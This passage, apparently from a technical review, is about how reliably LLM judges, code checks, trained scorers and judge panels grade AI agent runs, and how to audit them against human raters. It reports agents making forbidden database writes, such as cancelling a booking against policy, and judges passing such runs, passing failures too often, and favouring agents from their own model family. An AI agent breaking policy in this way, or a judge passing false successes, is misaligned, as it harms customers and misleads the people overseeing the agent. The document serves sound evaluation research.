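| GPT-4o | 42.3% (33) | 50.0% (39) | 25.6% (20) |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 33.3% (26) | 52.6% (41) | 29.5% (23) |

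The experts ranked GPT-4o above Qwen2.5-VL, but both automatic graders, the judge and the rules, ranked Qwen2.5-VL higher. Without the experts, an evaluator would probably have trusted the automatic ranking, because two very different methods agreed on it.

The sample is small, however. The two agents are separated by two runs under the judge, three under the rules and seven under the experts' labels. A 95% interval for the experts' gap, treating the two agents' results as independent, extends from about 6 percentage points in Qwen's favour to 24 in GPT-4o's. At the annotators' rate of disagreement, a second expert would change about eight of GPT-4o's 78 labels. So the table shows that agreement between a judge and a set of rules doesn't establish which agent is better, but it is weak evidence about these two agents.

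Chance may not be the whole explanation, since the same double reversal occurred on WorkArena++. Over all five benchmarks, the rules credited Qwen with 87% of the successes that experts gave it, but GPT-4o with only 52%. The judge credited Qwen with 142% and GPT-4o with 113%. Both graders were more generous to Qwen, and errors that favour one agent don't average out as the sample grows. (On the pooled figures the judge does get the order right, while the rules still have it backwards.)

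GPT-4o and the other models in this study are long out of date, so the error rates can't be used to estimate a current judge's. Later work gives some evidence on whether newer judges are still biased towards passing failed runs.

### Forbidden changes to a database

*When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) compared a judge with the official scoring of τ²-bench on 2,160 runs, 24 on each of 90 airline and retail tasks. The official scoring compares the final database and the required actions with an answer key. The main judge, GPT-4.1 mini, received the customer's situation, the conversation and the tool calls, but not the answer key or the company's policy. The four counts below follow from the totals Im reports.

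| | Official scoring: pass | Official scoring: fail |
|---|---|---|
| **Judge: pass** | 1,136 | 929 |
| **Judge: fail** | 17 | 78 |

The judge and the official scoring agree on 56.2% of runs, with a Cohen's kappa of about 0.07. A judge that passed every run would have agreed on 53.4%. Almost all of the disagreement comes from the judge passing runs that the official scoring failed. It passed 92.3% of those runs.

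Im also had the judge grade every run twice, and it gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time. Some of that consistency arises because the judge rarely failed a run. Two graders that passed runs at random at the judge's rate would agree about 90% of the time. Even ignoring chance agreement, high repeatability shows only that the judge would make the same errors if it graded the runs again.

To find out which grader was right, two people labelled 120 runs without seeing any grader's verdict or the answer key. Im drew more runs from some patterns of disagreement than from others and weighted the results to represent all 2,160 runs. The labellers answered three questions: whether the agent handled the request correctly, whether it followed policy, and whether it was right to change the database or leave it alone. The table gives each grader's weighted agreement with the labellers and its errors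 on the first question as shares of all runs. The write rule is a few lines of code that check whether the agent changed the database if and only if the task called for a change.

| Grader | Request | Policy | Decision to write | False passes | False fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official scoring | 81.8% | 65.3% | 75.8% | 7.0% | 11.2% |
| Write rule | 76.6% | 59.5% | 70.8% | 21.6% | 1.9% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 58.4% | 67.2% | 57.5% | 39.9% | 1.8% |
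| GPT-4.1 mini with policy | 62.2% | 67.1% | 60.0% | 37.8% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 73.7% | 59.9% | 67.3% | 13.1% | 13.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with policy | 58.0% | 46.0% | 55.7% | 0.0% | 42.0% |
| Passing every run | 56.8% | 68.8% | 55.6% | 43.2% | 0.0% |

The GPT-4.1 mini judge was barely better than passing every run when it assessed whether the agent handled the request correctly. It passed about 92% of the runs that people marked as failures. The official scoring did much better, but it still failed about a fifth of the runs that people thought the agent had handled correctly. No grader did better on policy than passing every run would have. The labellers also found policy the hardest question, and their agreement on it reached a kappa of only 0.31 after a second round.

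GPT-5.6 Sol, a 2026 model, made about as many false fails as false passes, so the lean towards passing was gone. When given the policy document, it leaned towards failing instead, and failed 40 of the 55 runs that people considered correct in every respect, compared with 11 without the document. The document made almost no difference to GPT-4.1 mini. A team that changes its judge's model or prompt therefore needs to measure the judge's false passes and false fails again.

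The paper focuses most on forbidden writes, which are changes to the database on tasks where the agent should have made none. In one run, the agent cancelled a booking at the customer's request even though the policy did not allow it. The conversation ended politely, and the judge passed the run. The labelled sample contains 11 runs with forbidden writes. GPT-4.1 mini passed all 11 when it had a shortened transcript and 10 when it had the full one. GPT-5.6 Sol passed six without the policy and none with it. The write rule caught all 11.

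That comparison is unfair to the judges. The rule uses the benchmark's answer key, which shows whether the task called for a write. That fact settles these cases, and no judge received it. The 11 out of 11 also follows from the definition of a forbidden write. Im counted a run as one if people thought the decision to write was wrong and the agent had made an unexpected write, which is what the rule detects.

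A better comparison uses all 53 runs in which people thought the agent had made the wrong decision about writing. The official scoring marked 40 of them as failures, GPT-5.6 Sol without the policy 34, the write rule 24, and GPT-4.1 mini between six and nine, depending on its input. In most of the runs the rule missed, a write was due but the agent wrote the wrong thing or wrote at the wrong time.

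Even so, someone who knows which kinds of request should change the database can write that down once, and code will then catch errors that a judge often misses. It would be useful to know how well a judge does when its prompt includes the same information, but none of Im's prompts did.

This preprint's only author and a colleague did the labelling, and all the LLM judges came from one company. The counts of agreement between the judge and the official scoring are more reliable than the table of human agreement, because they cover every run and don't depend on the labels. Most of the 95% intervals in that table extend about 10 points either way.

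### How reliable is the check?

Wei, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *OpenComputer*, report a much better result for checking by code. They generated 1,000 tasks in 33 desktop programs, and each task has code that reads the program's files, databases or settings after the agent has finished. Human annotators, this code and a judge each gave verdicts on 120 of the tasks. The judge read the agent's log, picked the steps most likely to matter, examined the screenshots from those steps, and requested more when needed. The code matched the human verdict on 113 tasks, and the judge matched it on 95.

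The judge's mistakes often involved details too small to see. In one spreadsheet task, the agent had to put "alpha" and "beta" in neighbouring cells but typed both words into one. The screenshot looked nearly right, but the contents of each cell were clear from the file.

The scoring code was less accurate at first. Wei and colleagues had an agent attempt 450 easier tasks and scored each run with both the code and a language model. The two disagreed on 159 tasks. The team examined these disagreements and attributed 76 to faults in the code, even though it had already passed its own tests. An automated procedure fixed the code in 68 of those cases.

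In one case, the agent had labelled three images in the photo program darktable, but the checking code searched the wrong database for the labels. The query failed, and the code counted the error as a missing label. It therefore marked four of the task's ten criteria as failed, although the agent had met all four.

On the 120 tasks with human verdicts, the code's agreement with people was 85.2% before the repairs and 94.1% after. Without the repairs, it would have matched people on about 102 tasks, only seven more than the judge. More than half of the code's lead therefore came from repairs that a language model had prompted, so a weaker grader can still be very useful for finding faults in a stronger one.

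The 450 calibration tasks used for the repairs were separate from the 120 tasks, but they used programs from the same collection, and the darktable repair would help with any task involving labels. This similarity isn't a problem, because the benchmark uses the repaired code for scoring. But Wei and colleagues also apply the repair procedure to randomly chosen tasks in the finished benchmark, and they don't say whether any of the 120 were among them. If some were, the 94.1% partly reflects tuning on the same runs, and a fresh sample would probably give a lower figure.

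The choice of tasks also favoured code. The team left out 17 tasks that code could not fully check, including some that depend on whether an arrow in a diagram visibly joins the right two boxes. A judge with screenshots might do better than code on those. Seventeen is few compared with 1,000, but the method also involves looking for tasks with states that code can inspect, so harder cases may never have become tasks.

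This repair procedure changes the code until it agrees with the language model on the criteria where the team blames the code. If the same model later serves as a judge, its agreement with the code partly results from those repairs. The procedure also never examines runs on which the two already agreed, so people still have to check runs where both graders give the same verdict.

### Judges that inspect the environment

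In all these comparisons, the code had better evidence than the judge because it read the database or the file, while the judge had a transcript, a page outline or screenshots. The results therefore don't show how well a language model would judge with the same access.

A judge that is itself an agent can get that access. *AJ-Bench* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) credits Zhuge and colleagues with introducing this approach in 2025 as Agent-as-a-Judge. The judge reads the task and the record of the run, decides what to verify, then calls tools and reads the results until it can give a verdict. For the airline's missing refund, it could query the refund records for the customer's card instead of relying on the closing message.

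*AJ-Bench* tests such judges on 516 labelled runs from 155 tasks. The tasks involve web research, files and databases, and office software. For the last two groups, Shi and colleagues replay the agent's recorded actions to recreate the final state, and the judge then explores it. They score judges by F1, which combines precision P and recall R:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Here both refer to successful runs, and the scores below are on a scale from 0 to 100.

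| Judge model | Without tools | With tools |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini, low reasoning effort | 59.0 | 72.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 64.5 | 77.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 75.1 | not in the main comparison |

Tools raised the scores of both DeepSeek and GPT-5 mini by about 13 points. With tools, DeepSeek beat the best judges without them, but GPT-5 mini still scored below Gemini without any, so Shi and colleagues' claim that their judges with tools beat the best judges without them holds only for DeepSeek. These results don't show that adding tools is always better value than using a stronger model, especially since judging with tools costs much more.

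The scores without tools are also worse than they may look. In the PowerPoint tasks, the published error rates imply equal numbers of successful and failed runs, so a grader that passed everything would have 50% precision, 100% recall and an F1 of about 67. GPT-5 mini without tools scored 45. It passed only a third of the successful runs, presumably because it couldn't confirm from the record of clicks that the slides were right. With tools it passed 71% of them, and its false passes hardly changed. In the broad web-research tasks, tools instead reduced the share of failed items it passed from 40% to 18%, but slightly increased its false fails.

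Tools don't always help. In a smaller test with four more models, Claude Sonnet 4.5's score on file tasks fell from 69.8 to 62.7 when it could open the files. Shi and colleagues sorted DeepSeek's errors and found that it seldom chose the wrong tool. In most groups of tasks, it more often misread what the tool returned or drew the wrong conclusion from the right evidence.

In one of these errors, the task was to find all files with duplicate content and move them to a folder. The agent moved one file of each pair and left the other in place. The judge confirmed this, considered the interpretation in which both files should move, and accepted the agent's interpretation as defensible. The label, which started from the benchmark's checking script, required both to move. The judge was wrong according to the script, but some users would have been content with the agent's work, so it is hard to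 tell whether the judge erred or the task was ambiguous.

Dücker, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments*, study work that a fixed check could hardly score. Their dataset, BankerVerifierBench, covers 24 tasks for junior investment bankers, such as building a valuation model in a spreadsheet and presenting it in slides. Each task has one run and a rubric of 67 to 128 yes-or-no criteria, with 2,464 criteria in total. Two practising bankers judged every criterion using the original files. They agreed on 92.1% of the criteria (kappa 0.82), and a senior reviewer settled the rest.

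The team compared four kinds of automated grader, which they call verifiers. AutoRubric gives a language model the transcript but not the files. Archipelago gives the model the text extracted from every file that changed. An implementation of Agent-as-a-Judge opens files in a planned sequence. Gandalf, the team's own verifier, is an agent that chooses which files to open and what code to run for each criterion. It works in the same environment as the graded agent, so it can read a spreadsheet's formulas as well as the numbers they produce. Evaluators can also give it a page of professional conventions, such as which accounting figures should carry a minus sign.

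A judge with this much access could alter the work it grades. Gandalf therefore starts only after the run has ended and works on a temporary copy, under a separate user account whose tools cannot change the agent's files or the environment's data. Any judge with tools needs similar protection. Without it, a judge that opens a database to look for a refund might leave a row behind, and the next grader would score that row as the agent's work.

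Bankers marked 66.3% of the criteria as met, so a grader that always answered "met" would be right about two-thirds of the time. Dücker and colleagues therefore compute F1 for the unmet criteria, on which such a grader scores zero. *AJ-Bench* computes F1 for successes, on which a grader that passes everything can score fairly well, so the two benchmarks' figures aren't comparable. With Gemini 3 Flash as its model, Gandalf scored 0.864, against 0.852 for the best of the other three, at a fifth of the cost. With GPT-5.4 models, it led by more than 0.12, also at lower cost.

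On the banking tasks, Gandalf's clearest advantage with Gemini was its price. The F1 difference of 0.012 is small, and because the 2,464 criteria come from only 24 runs, a few unusual runs could affect many verdicts. On a second dataset of personal-productivity tasks, Gandalf scored 0.955 and the best alternative scored 0.934. AutoRubric, which never sees the files, came close to the top on that dataset but did worse on the banking tasks. Archipelago showed the opposite pattern. This suggests that access to files matters most when they contain the evidence, and that a transcript may be enough when the work consists mainly of tool calls with recorded results.

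The same team built the verifier and both datasets. The code and the banking data are public, so others can repeat the banking part, but the team has not released the second dataset.

### Faults that leave the outcome intact

A judge that inspects only the final state misses the same errors as an outcome check. An agent that skips the eligibility check before a refund still leaves a correct database if the customer happens to qualify. Rabinovich and colleagues, cited by Im, found that in τ²-bench's airline tasks, between 8% and 17% of the calls that changed data broke the policy even though the final database was right.

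Im reports that in Mohammadi's *trajectory-judge*, judges caught 45% of the faults in runs where the final answer was correct. If that figure describes the judge that saw only the request and the reply, its detection rate on those runs was not much higher than its false-alarm rate of 33%.

Showing a judge the steps doesn't guarantee that it will notice a fault in them. In the web study, Lù and colleagues also asked the judges about side effects and repetition. GPT-4o caught 97% of the runs in which the agent repeated itself, and 80% of the runs it flagged for repetition were real cases. Repetition is easy to find in a list of actions. For side effects, GPT-4o flagged 92% of the real cases, but only 8% of its flags were correct. The published rates fit 72 real cases among 1,106 test runs, which means that GPT-4o flagged more than three quarters of all runs for side effects and did hardly better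 than flagging them at random.

An outcome check that looks only at the final state passes runs that contain faults like these, so it can't be used to test whether a judge detects them. Evaluators need labels for the individual steps. People can label the steps, or evaluators can plant the faults, as Mohammadi did.

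## Adding trained scorers or more judges

A team with labels for runs or steps can use them to train a scorer as well as to test a judge. It can also add more judges and let them vote. Both options cost far less than human review. How much evidence they add depends on where the scorer's labels came from and how often the judges make the same mistakes.

### How a trained scorer works

The team labels a set of runs, fits a model that predicts the labels, and sets a threshold score above which a run passes. Raising the threshold removes some false passes but adds false fails, so the team should choose the threshold using runs left out of training.

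The labels can also be preferences. Somebody compares two runs, A and B, of the same task and says which is better, and the model learns scores s that predict these choices:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B))

If A scores one point more than B, the model predicts that people will prefer A 73% of the time. This prediction depends only on the difference between the scores, so preferences alone don't show whether either run succeeded. The team still needs some pass-or-fail labels to set a threshold.

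Some scorers predict final success and others judge single steps. An airline agent that opens the wrong booking, notices, and then cancels the right one has a faulty step but a good outcome. *CUARewardBench* (Youtu-Agent Team, 2025) counts a step as correct if it makes success more likely. It has human verdicts on 272 runs of desktop tasks and on 346 steps. The best single model judged 82% of the runs correctly but only 68% of the steps. Calling every step correct would have scored 53% on the steps. The team deliberately included bad steps that look reasonable, so ordinary steps may be easier to judge.

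### Where the labels come from

*CUARewardBench* also tests a trained scorer, SE-WSM-7B. Its developers trained it on 860 runs of 43 tasks in the Chrome browser, with labels from GPT-4o. It agreed with the human verdict on 54.8% of the 272 runs, while the untrained version, given the same prompt, agreed on 59.6%. The trained scorer passed only 20% of the successful runs.

The Youtu-Agent Team blames the narrow range of training tasks, but that may not be the whole explanation. Judging by the published rates, the trained and untrained versions each got 21 of the benchmark's 30 Chrome runs right. Thirty runs are too few to rule out a small gain, and without a version trained on human labels, we can't tell how much of the problem came from GPT-4o's labels.

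Wan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had better results in *SeekJudge* with a larger set of machine-made labels. In their pipeline, DeepSeek-V3.2 processes a text timeline of the run and queries Gemini 3.0 Flash about individual screenshots. They used about 20 human-labelled runs to help tune the pipeline's prompts, ran it on 10,905 tasks, and trained a small model, SeekJudge-9B, to reproduce its outputs. SeekJudge-9B scores each run on seven scales, such as how much of the task the agent completed. A regression model combines these into one score, and a threshold turns that score into a verdict.

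The table shows results on 278 runs with human labels. F1 for steps is for finding the faulty ones.

| Grader | Precision, runs | Recall, runs | F1, runs | F1, steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human expert | 80.3 | 84.1 | 82.2 | not reported |
| Codex with GPT-5.5 | 87.2 | 70.3 | 77.9 | not reported |
| SeekJudge with large models | 64.0 | 90.3 | 74.9 | 45.7 |
| SeekJudge-9B | 68.6 | 80.8 | 74.2 | 38.0 |

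The small model judges whole runs nearly as well as the large ones, although the DeepSeek model in that row is newer than the one that supplied the training data. It finds only a third of the faulty steps. Wan and colleagues kept only the test tasks on which their original pipeline was unsure, so the scores are for hard cases and may understate how well SeekJudge does on ordinary runs.

A scorer trained on a judge's verdicts learns the judge's systematic mistakes. If the judge treats an agent's confident closing message as evidence of success, the scorer will probably learn to do the same. Random mistakes are less of a problem because they have no pattern to learn, so a scorer can end up somewhat more accurate than the verdicts it was trained on.

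Agreement between the scorer and the judge can't show whether this has happened. Suppose the judge is right on 80% of runs and the scorer agrees with it on 95%. The scorer's accuracy could be anywhere from 75% to 85%. If the judge were right on only 60%, the agreement could still be 95%. High agreement shows that training worked, but it isn't more evidence that the judge is right.

A scorer trained on outcome checks learns the checks' errors instead of a judge's. In *Video-Based Reward Modeling for Computer-Use Agents*, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a scorer on about 53,000 examples, of which 23,000 were agents' runs labelled by a benchmark's scripts. The rest came mostly from successful demonstrations, so the team created failures by having GPT-5.2 write plausible instructions that the recorded actions did not fulfil. The scorer reached 84.7% accuracy on the team's own benchmark,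 compared with 75.0% for GPT-5.2. That lead is evidence that the scorer is better at recognising real success only to the extent that the test labels are more accurate than the scripts. If the same scripts labelled the test, the scorer could raise its accuracy by copying their mistakes.

Those mistakes can be frequent. The rules in Lù and colleagues' web study recognised only 56% of the successful runs, so a scorer that learned them perfectly would mark the other 44% as failures. Rules for computer-use agents make mistakes too. Wan and colleagues compared a Codex judge with the rules on about 1,000 runs and found 71 disagreements. People who reviewed these disagreements without seeing either verdict sided with the judge more often than with the rules.

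A team can check whether a trained scorer adds anything by running it on cases where people have found the judge to be wrong. If the scorer repeats most of the judge's mistakes, its main advantage over the judge is that it costs less to run.

### What judge errors do to rankings and training

Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation*, introduce MobileJudgeBench, a set of 931 human-labelled runs by four phone agents on tasks from six benchmarks. They tested 30 judges, combining each of six judging methods with each of five models. Accuracy ranged from 76.4% to 90.9%. The best judge used a simple prompt with up to 48 screenshots, and more elaborate methods seldom beat that approach.

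To see how errors affect rankings, Wang and colleagues treated each agent-benchmark pair as a separate agent. They ranked these 24 by success rate, first with the human labels and then with each judge's verdicts. Some judges moved an agent by as many as 13 places. The last column below is the average gap between an agent's success rate according to the judge and its rate according to the human labels.

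| Judge | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Rank correlation with humans | Average gap, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple prompt, Gemini 3 Flash | 90.9% | 87.6% | 96.3% | 0.97 | 6.4 |
| SPA-Bench method, Qwen2.5-VL | 80.1% | 73.3% | 98.2% | 0.92 | 17.3 |
| AndroidArena method, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 79.0% | 91.1% | 66.9% | 0.69 | 14.8 |

The Qwen and Claude judges are about equally accurate, but their errors affect agent scores and rankings differently. The Qwen judge passed too many runs and badly overestimated success rates, but it mostly ranked the agents in the right order. The Claude judge missed a third of the successes and ranked the agents much less accurately. Across all 30 judges, F1 correlated strongly with ranking quality (0.90), while precision did not correlate with it (0.00).

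These rank correlations probably overstate how well the judges can rank agents. Human-labeled success rates for the 24 pairings of agent and benchmark range from 14% to 89%, partly because some benchmarks are harder than others, and a judge can get most of that order right without being able to separate two similar agents on the same tasks. On one of the six benchmarks, three of the four agents had success rates between 50.0% and 51.6% from about 30 runs each, which is too close to rank them with any confidence even using the human labels.

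Wang and colleagues also used judges to train agents, rewarding an agent whenever the judge passed its run. They compared three judge models with the benchmark's checking code, and also used that code to score the trained agents.

| Source of reward | Accuracy of the reward | Agent's best success rate | Success rate at the end of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking code | 94.6% | 36.8% | 36.8% |
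| GPT-5-mini judge | 92.2% | 30.2% | 30.2% |
| GPT-5.2 judge | 88.8% | 27.9% | 25.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL judge | 88.8% | 26.4% | 25.9% |

More accurate rewards produced better agents, but the evidence is weak. The reported computing time is consistent with one training run per reward. In similar experiments, Wan and colleagues found that repeated runs had a standard deviation of about 2 points, so only the checking code's lead is clearly larger than chance would explain. The checking code also had an advantage because it supplied both the reward and the final score.

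Agents that Wan and colleagues trained with SeekJudge had a success rate on the test tasks 3.3 percentage points higher than agents trained with the benchmark's rules, even though those same rules scored the test. The agents trained with the rules still had the highest success rate on the training tasks. With only 12 to 24 tasks in each domain, they may have overfitted the training tasks.

### The arithmetic of a panel

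A panel of judges usually decides by majority vote. Suppose three judges each err on 20% of runs. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong when exactly two err or when all three do:

3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 0.104

If three judges each err on 20% of runs, and their errors are independent, their majority vote errs on 10.4%, about half as often as one judge. If the three always make the same mistakes, the panel errs on 20%, the same as one judge.

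Real judges are somewhere in between. Suppose all of them are wrong on the same 10% of runs, perhaps because the transcript omits a deciding fact. If each judge has a 20% error rate overall, it is wrong on about 11% of the remaining runs. If those other errors are independent, the majority vote is wrong on about 3.4% of the remaining runs, and the total error rate is 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.034, or about 13%.

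| How the judges' errors are related | Three judges | Nine judges |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 10.4% | 2.0% |
| Shared on 10% of runs, otherwise independent | 13.1% | 10.1% |
| Identical | 20.0% | 20.0% |

No panel of such judges can get below 10%, however large it is.

A common summary of this effect is the effective number of judges,

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

where n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. In the middle row ρ is 0.44, so nine judges provide about as much information as two independent ones. As the panel grows, n_eff approaches 1/ρ and never exceeds it.

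Asking one judge several times corrects only the errors that vary between attempts. If a judge gives the right verdict on a run 70% of the time, a majority of three attempts is right 78% of the time, but if the judge is right only 30% of the time, the majority is right 22% of the time. Mohammadi took the majority of three verdicts on each run from a judge that checked every step. Of 50 replies that contained an invented promise, the vote caught 8 and a single attempt caught 9. A vote could have corrected almost nothing for Im's main judge, because it repeated its own verdict 98.2% of the time.

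### How often models make the same mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) studied the answers of hundreds of models to multiple-choice questions. In one dataset, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choice. Models from the same company agreed more often on their errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Kim and colleagues say that concurrent work by Goel and colleagues, using a different measure, also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes.

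Later studies measured the correlation among judges directly. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from another, or answered similar questions, and their answers were compared with the majority of 100 human annotators. On the main dataset, the average error correlation was 0.39, which makes the nine judges equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. The panel was right on 72.0% of items and the best single judge on 71.8%. On two other datasets, the best judge beat the panel by 2.5 and 6.5 points. When all nine judges agreed, they were still wrong 9% of the time.

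The strongest models share more of their errors than weaker ones do. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked LLM judges which of two responses was better. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 averaged 92% accuracy, with an error correlation of 0.56. At those rates, when one judge is wrong about a pair, each of the others has about a 60% chance of being wrong too. The three together are equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges, and their majority vote was right on 93.3% of pairs.

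Adding five small, weaker open models to a panel of six judges made the panel more independent and slightly more accurate. The original six, made up of the three leading judges and three Gemini models, were equivalent to 1.9 independent judges, and their majority was right on 90.0% of the same pairs. The panel of eleven was equivalent to 3.8 independent judges and was right on 91.5%, still below the 93.3% of the three leading judges alone. Part of the gain in accuracy may come from ties, which counted as wrong and could occur with six judges but not with eleven. On a second dataset, the panel that included the small models was the most accurate, with a majority that was right on 71.3% of pairs. The majority of the three leading judges was right on 68.0%, slightly below those judges' average individual accuracy.

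Shared errors also affect significance tests. If ten judges score the same 100 runs, the sample size is still 100, and treating the votes as 1,000 independent observations makes the result look too certain. On one group of questions, Hossain and colleagues found that this mistake produced a significant difference in 28% of samples where a test based on the 100 items found none.

None of these three studies used agent runs, where the judges may also all be missing the same information. Advani found the same bias in GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Llama 3.3-70B. All three rated runs where the agent admitted failure as more likely to have failed than runs where it confidently claimed success, regardless of the actual outcome. On a second benchmark, where agents wrote no closing message, the judges instead tended to treat a long series of calls as a sign that the task was complete. A panel of these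 judges would repeat both mistakes.

MobileJudgeBench also found that judges share errors. When the five existing methods all used GPT-5-mini, at least four of them were wrong on the same 48 runs, compared with about three expected if they had erred independently at their measured rates. With Qwen2.5-VL, there were 78 such runs. The two lists had 22 runs in common, more than five times as many as chance would produce. Some of this overlap must come from runs that are hard for any grader. But the models also had different weaknesses, since GPT-5-mini's shared errors were mostly false fails and Qwen's were nearly all false passes.

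### Judges that favour their own family

A judge can also share errors with the agent it scores, which can favour one agent over another. Suppose two agents, one of them from the judge's own model family, each succeed on half their tasks. The judge passes 90% of good runs from either agent, but it passes 30% of bad runs from the agent in its family and 20% from the other. The agent in the judge's family then scores 60% and the other scores 55%, although the two agents are equally good.

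Measuring this bias is difficult because a judge may prefer its own model's work when that work is better. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) therefore compares the judge's score for its own response with a trusted judgment of the same response. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, instead compares how the judge and outside judges rank the same answer. Every judge ranked its own answer higher than the outside judges did, even Qwen, whose answers came first in fewer than 1% of judgments.

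Hiding which model wrote each answer removed only about 8% of the bias, and Kim and colleagues' results suggest why. When they used one model's answers to mark another's, a wrong answer counted as correct if both models had made the same mistake. This inflated the scores of weaker models, especially those from the judge's own company, and it didn't depend on the judge recognising which model wrote an answer. Similarly, a judge that misreads a refund policy may pass an agent that makes the same mistake.

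The bias also appears in customer service. In *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* (2026), four judges scored agents that handled complaints, and each favored agents from its own family most, though the effect was weakest for GPT-5. Not all models show this bias. *Play Favorites* (2025) found it in GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but hardly at all in weaker Claude models, and Llama 3 8B scored its own output more harshly. Choosing a judge from another family is sensible, but a team still needs human labels for each agent to check whether the judge applies the same standard to all of them.

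### When a panel is worth having

A panel often beats its typical member even if it doesn't beat its best one. Kohli's nine judges averaged 67.5% on the main dataset, 4.5 points below their joint verdict. A team without human labels doesn't know which judge is best, so using a panel protects it from choosing a bad one. Kohli notes that Verga and colleagues, who made the well-known early case for panels in 2024, compared their panel with the average judge.

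Disagreement within a panel also shows which runs need a closer look. The Youtu-Agent Team combined Qwen2.5VL-32B with two differently prompted copies of GLM-4.5V. The majority verdict was right on 83.1% of the 272 runs, only slightly more than the best single judge's 82.0%. The team then accepted a verdict only when all three agreed. The published rates imply the following counts.

| Panel's votes | Runs | Majority correct | Accuracy |
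|---|---|---|---|
| All three agree | 178 | 163 | 92% |
| Two against one | 94 | 63 | 67% |

If people reviewed the 94 split runs, about a third of the total, and made no mistakes, overall accuracy would rise from 83% to about 94%. The other 15 errors, nine false passes and six false fails, would remain because all three judges gave the same wrong verdict. Reviewers could find these errors only by also checking some of the unanimous verdicts.

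## Measuring agreement with human raters

Several of the studies above treated human labels as the correct verdicts, so their findings depend on how accurate those labels are. An audit compares the judge's verdicts with people's on a sample of runs. A single hurried annotator who can see the judge's verdicts will often produce a high agreement rate, so most of the work in an audit is making sure that the raters have a real chance to disagree.

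### Running the audit

The evaluators first define what the raters have to decide. For the airline agent, "did the agent succeed?" is too vague, because it leaves open whether a run passes when the refund is right but the reply gives the wrong arrival date. If each rater settles such cases alone, they will disagree for reasons unrelated to the judge. Ma, Feng and colleagues (2026) had people check the simulated user as well as the agent in *MM-ToolSandBox*, a benchmark for agents that read images and call tools. Under the instructions, a simulated user still passed if it sounded slightly unnatural or gave up early because the agent seemed to have made a mistake.

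The sample should include several agents, easy and hard tasks, and both runs that the judge passed and runs it failed. Ma and colleagues took 20 runs from each of five agent configurations. The 100 runs are enough to estimate a rough overall error rate, but 20 are too few to estimate one for each configuration, since a judge that errs on 14% of runs makes only about three mistakes in 20. A team that oversamples rare verdicts must weight the results afterwards, as Im did.

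Raters shouldn't see the judge's verdict, and preferably shouldn't know which agent they are scoring. The two raters in *PAST-Bench* (Xue, Ding and colleagues, 2026), which tests whether personal assistants improve with experience, didn't see the judge's score, each other's scores or the model's name.

At least two people should score each run independently. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *OSWorld-Pro*, learned this while labelling every step of long computer tasks, which took an annotator 5 to 20 hours per task. At first, an experienced reviewer commented on the annotator's labels. Reviewers were good at pointing out particular faults but struggled to check everything, so the team had them label the whole run themselves before seeing the annotator's work. Software then highlighted the differences for the two to discuss.

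Someone must then settle the raters' disagreements by majority vote, discussion or asking a third person. The evaluators should calculate how often the raters agreed before this step, because afterwards each item has only one label. They then report that figure alongside how often the judge agreed with the settled labels and its numbers of false passes and false fails.

### What the raters should see

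If the judge and the raters both read only the conversation and the tool calls, the audit tests whether the judge applies the rubric as people do. Low agreement then points to the judge model, its prompt or an unclear rubric, because missing evidence can't explain it. However, if a tool reported a refund that never reached the database, the raters will probably make the same mistake as the judge, and their wrong verdicts will count as agreement.

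If the raters can also open the database, the audit tests whether the judge's verdict is right. That matters more to anyone who relies on the score, but the audit can't show whether a wrong verdict came from bad reasoning or from a record the judge needed and was never given.

Ma and colleagues gave the human raters the same information as the judge: its instructions, the criteria for completing the task and the list of changes to the database. Lù and colleagues' experts had more information than the judges because they could open the website.

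A team can get both results from the same raters by having them record one verdict after seeing only the judge's material and a second after opening the environment. Suppose the judge disagrees with the first verdicts on 6 of 100 runs and with the second on 20. The raters must have changed their verdict on at least 14 runs after seeing the environment. Rewriting the judge's prompt would do little for those runs, but giving the judge the database records might help.

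### Why raw agreement misleads

Suppose 90 of 100 runs succeed and the judge passes all 100. It agrees with the raters on 90% of runs without having detected a single failure. Cohen's kappa corrects for this, because chance alone would produce the same agreement:

pₑ = 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9

κ = (0.9 − 0.9) / (1 − 0.9) = 0

Ma and colleagues' benchmark includes a similar real case. A second judge checks whether the simulated user behaved plausibly, and one annotator labelled 100 runs to test that judge.

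| | Human: plausible | Human: implausible |
|---|---|---|
| **Judge: plausible** | 73 | 6 |
| **Judge: implausible** | 17 | 4 |

The judge agreed with the annotator on 77% of runs, but a judge that passed every run would have agreed on 90%. The judge's kappa was 0.14, and it passed six of the ten runs that the annotator marked as failures.

Kappa, however, depends on how common success is. Suppose a judge passes 95% of good runs and fails 90% of bad ones. If half the runs are good, agreement is 92.5% and kappa is 0.85. If 95% are good, agreement rises to about 95% but kappa falls to 0.61, although the judge hasn't changed. Kappa alone is therefore not enough to compare audits with different success rates.

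Kappa also doesn't show whether a judge tends to pass too many runs or too few. Ma and colleagues compared four models as judges of the agent, using the majority labels of three experts, which passed 44 runs and failed 56. The counts below are calculated from the published error rates.

| Judge | Kappa | False passes | False fails | Runs passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 0.71 | 2 | 12 | 34 |
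| Qwen 3.5-397B | 0.74 | 10 | 3 | 51 |
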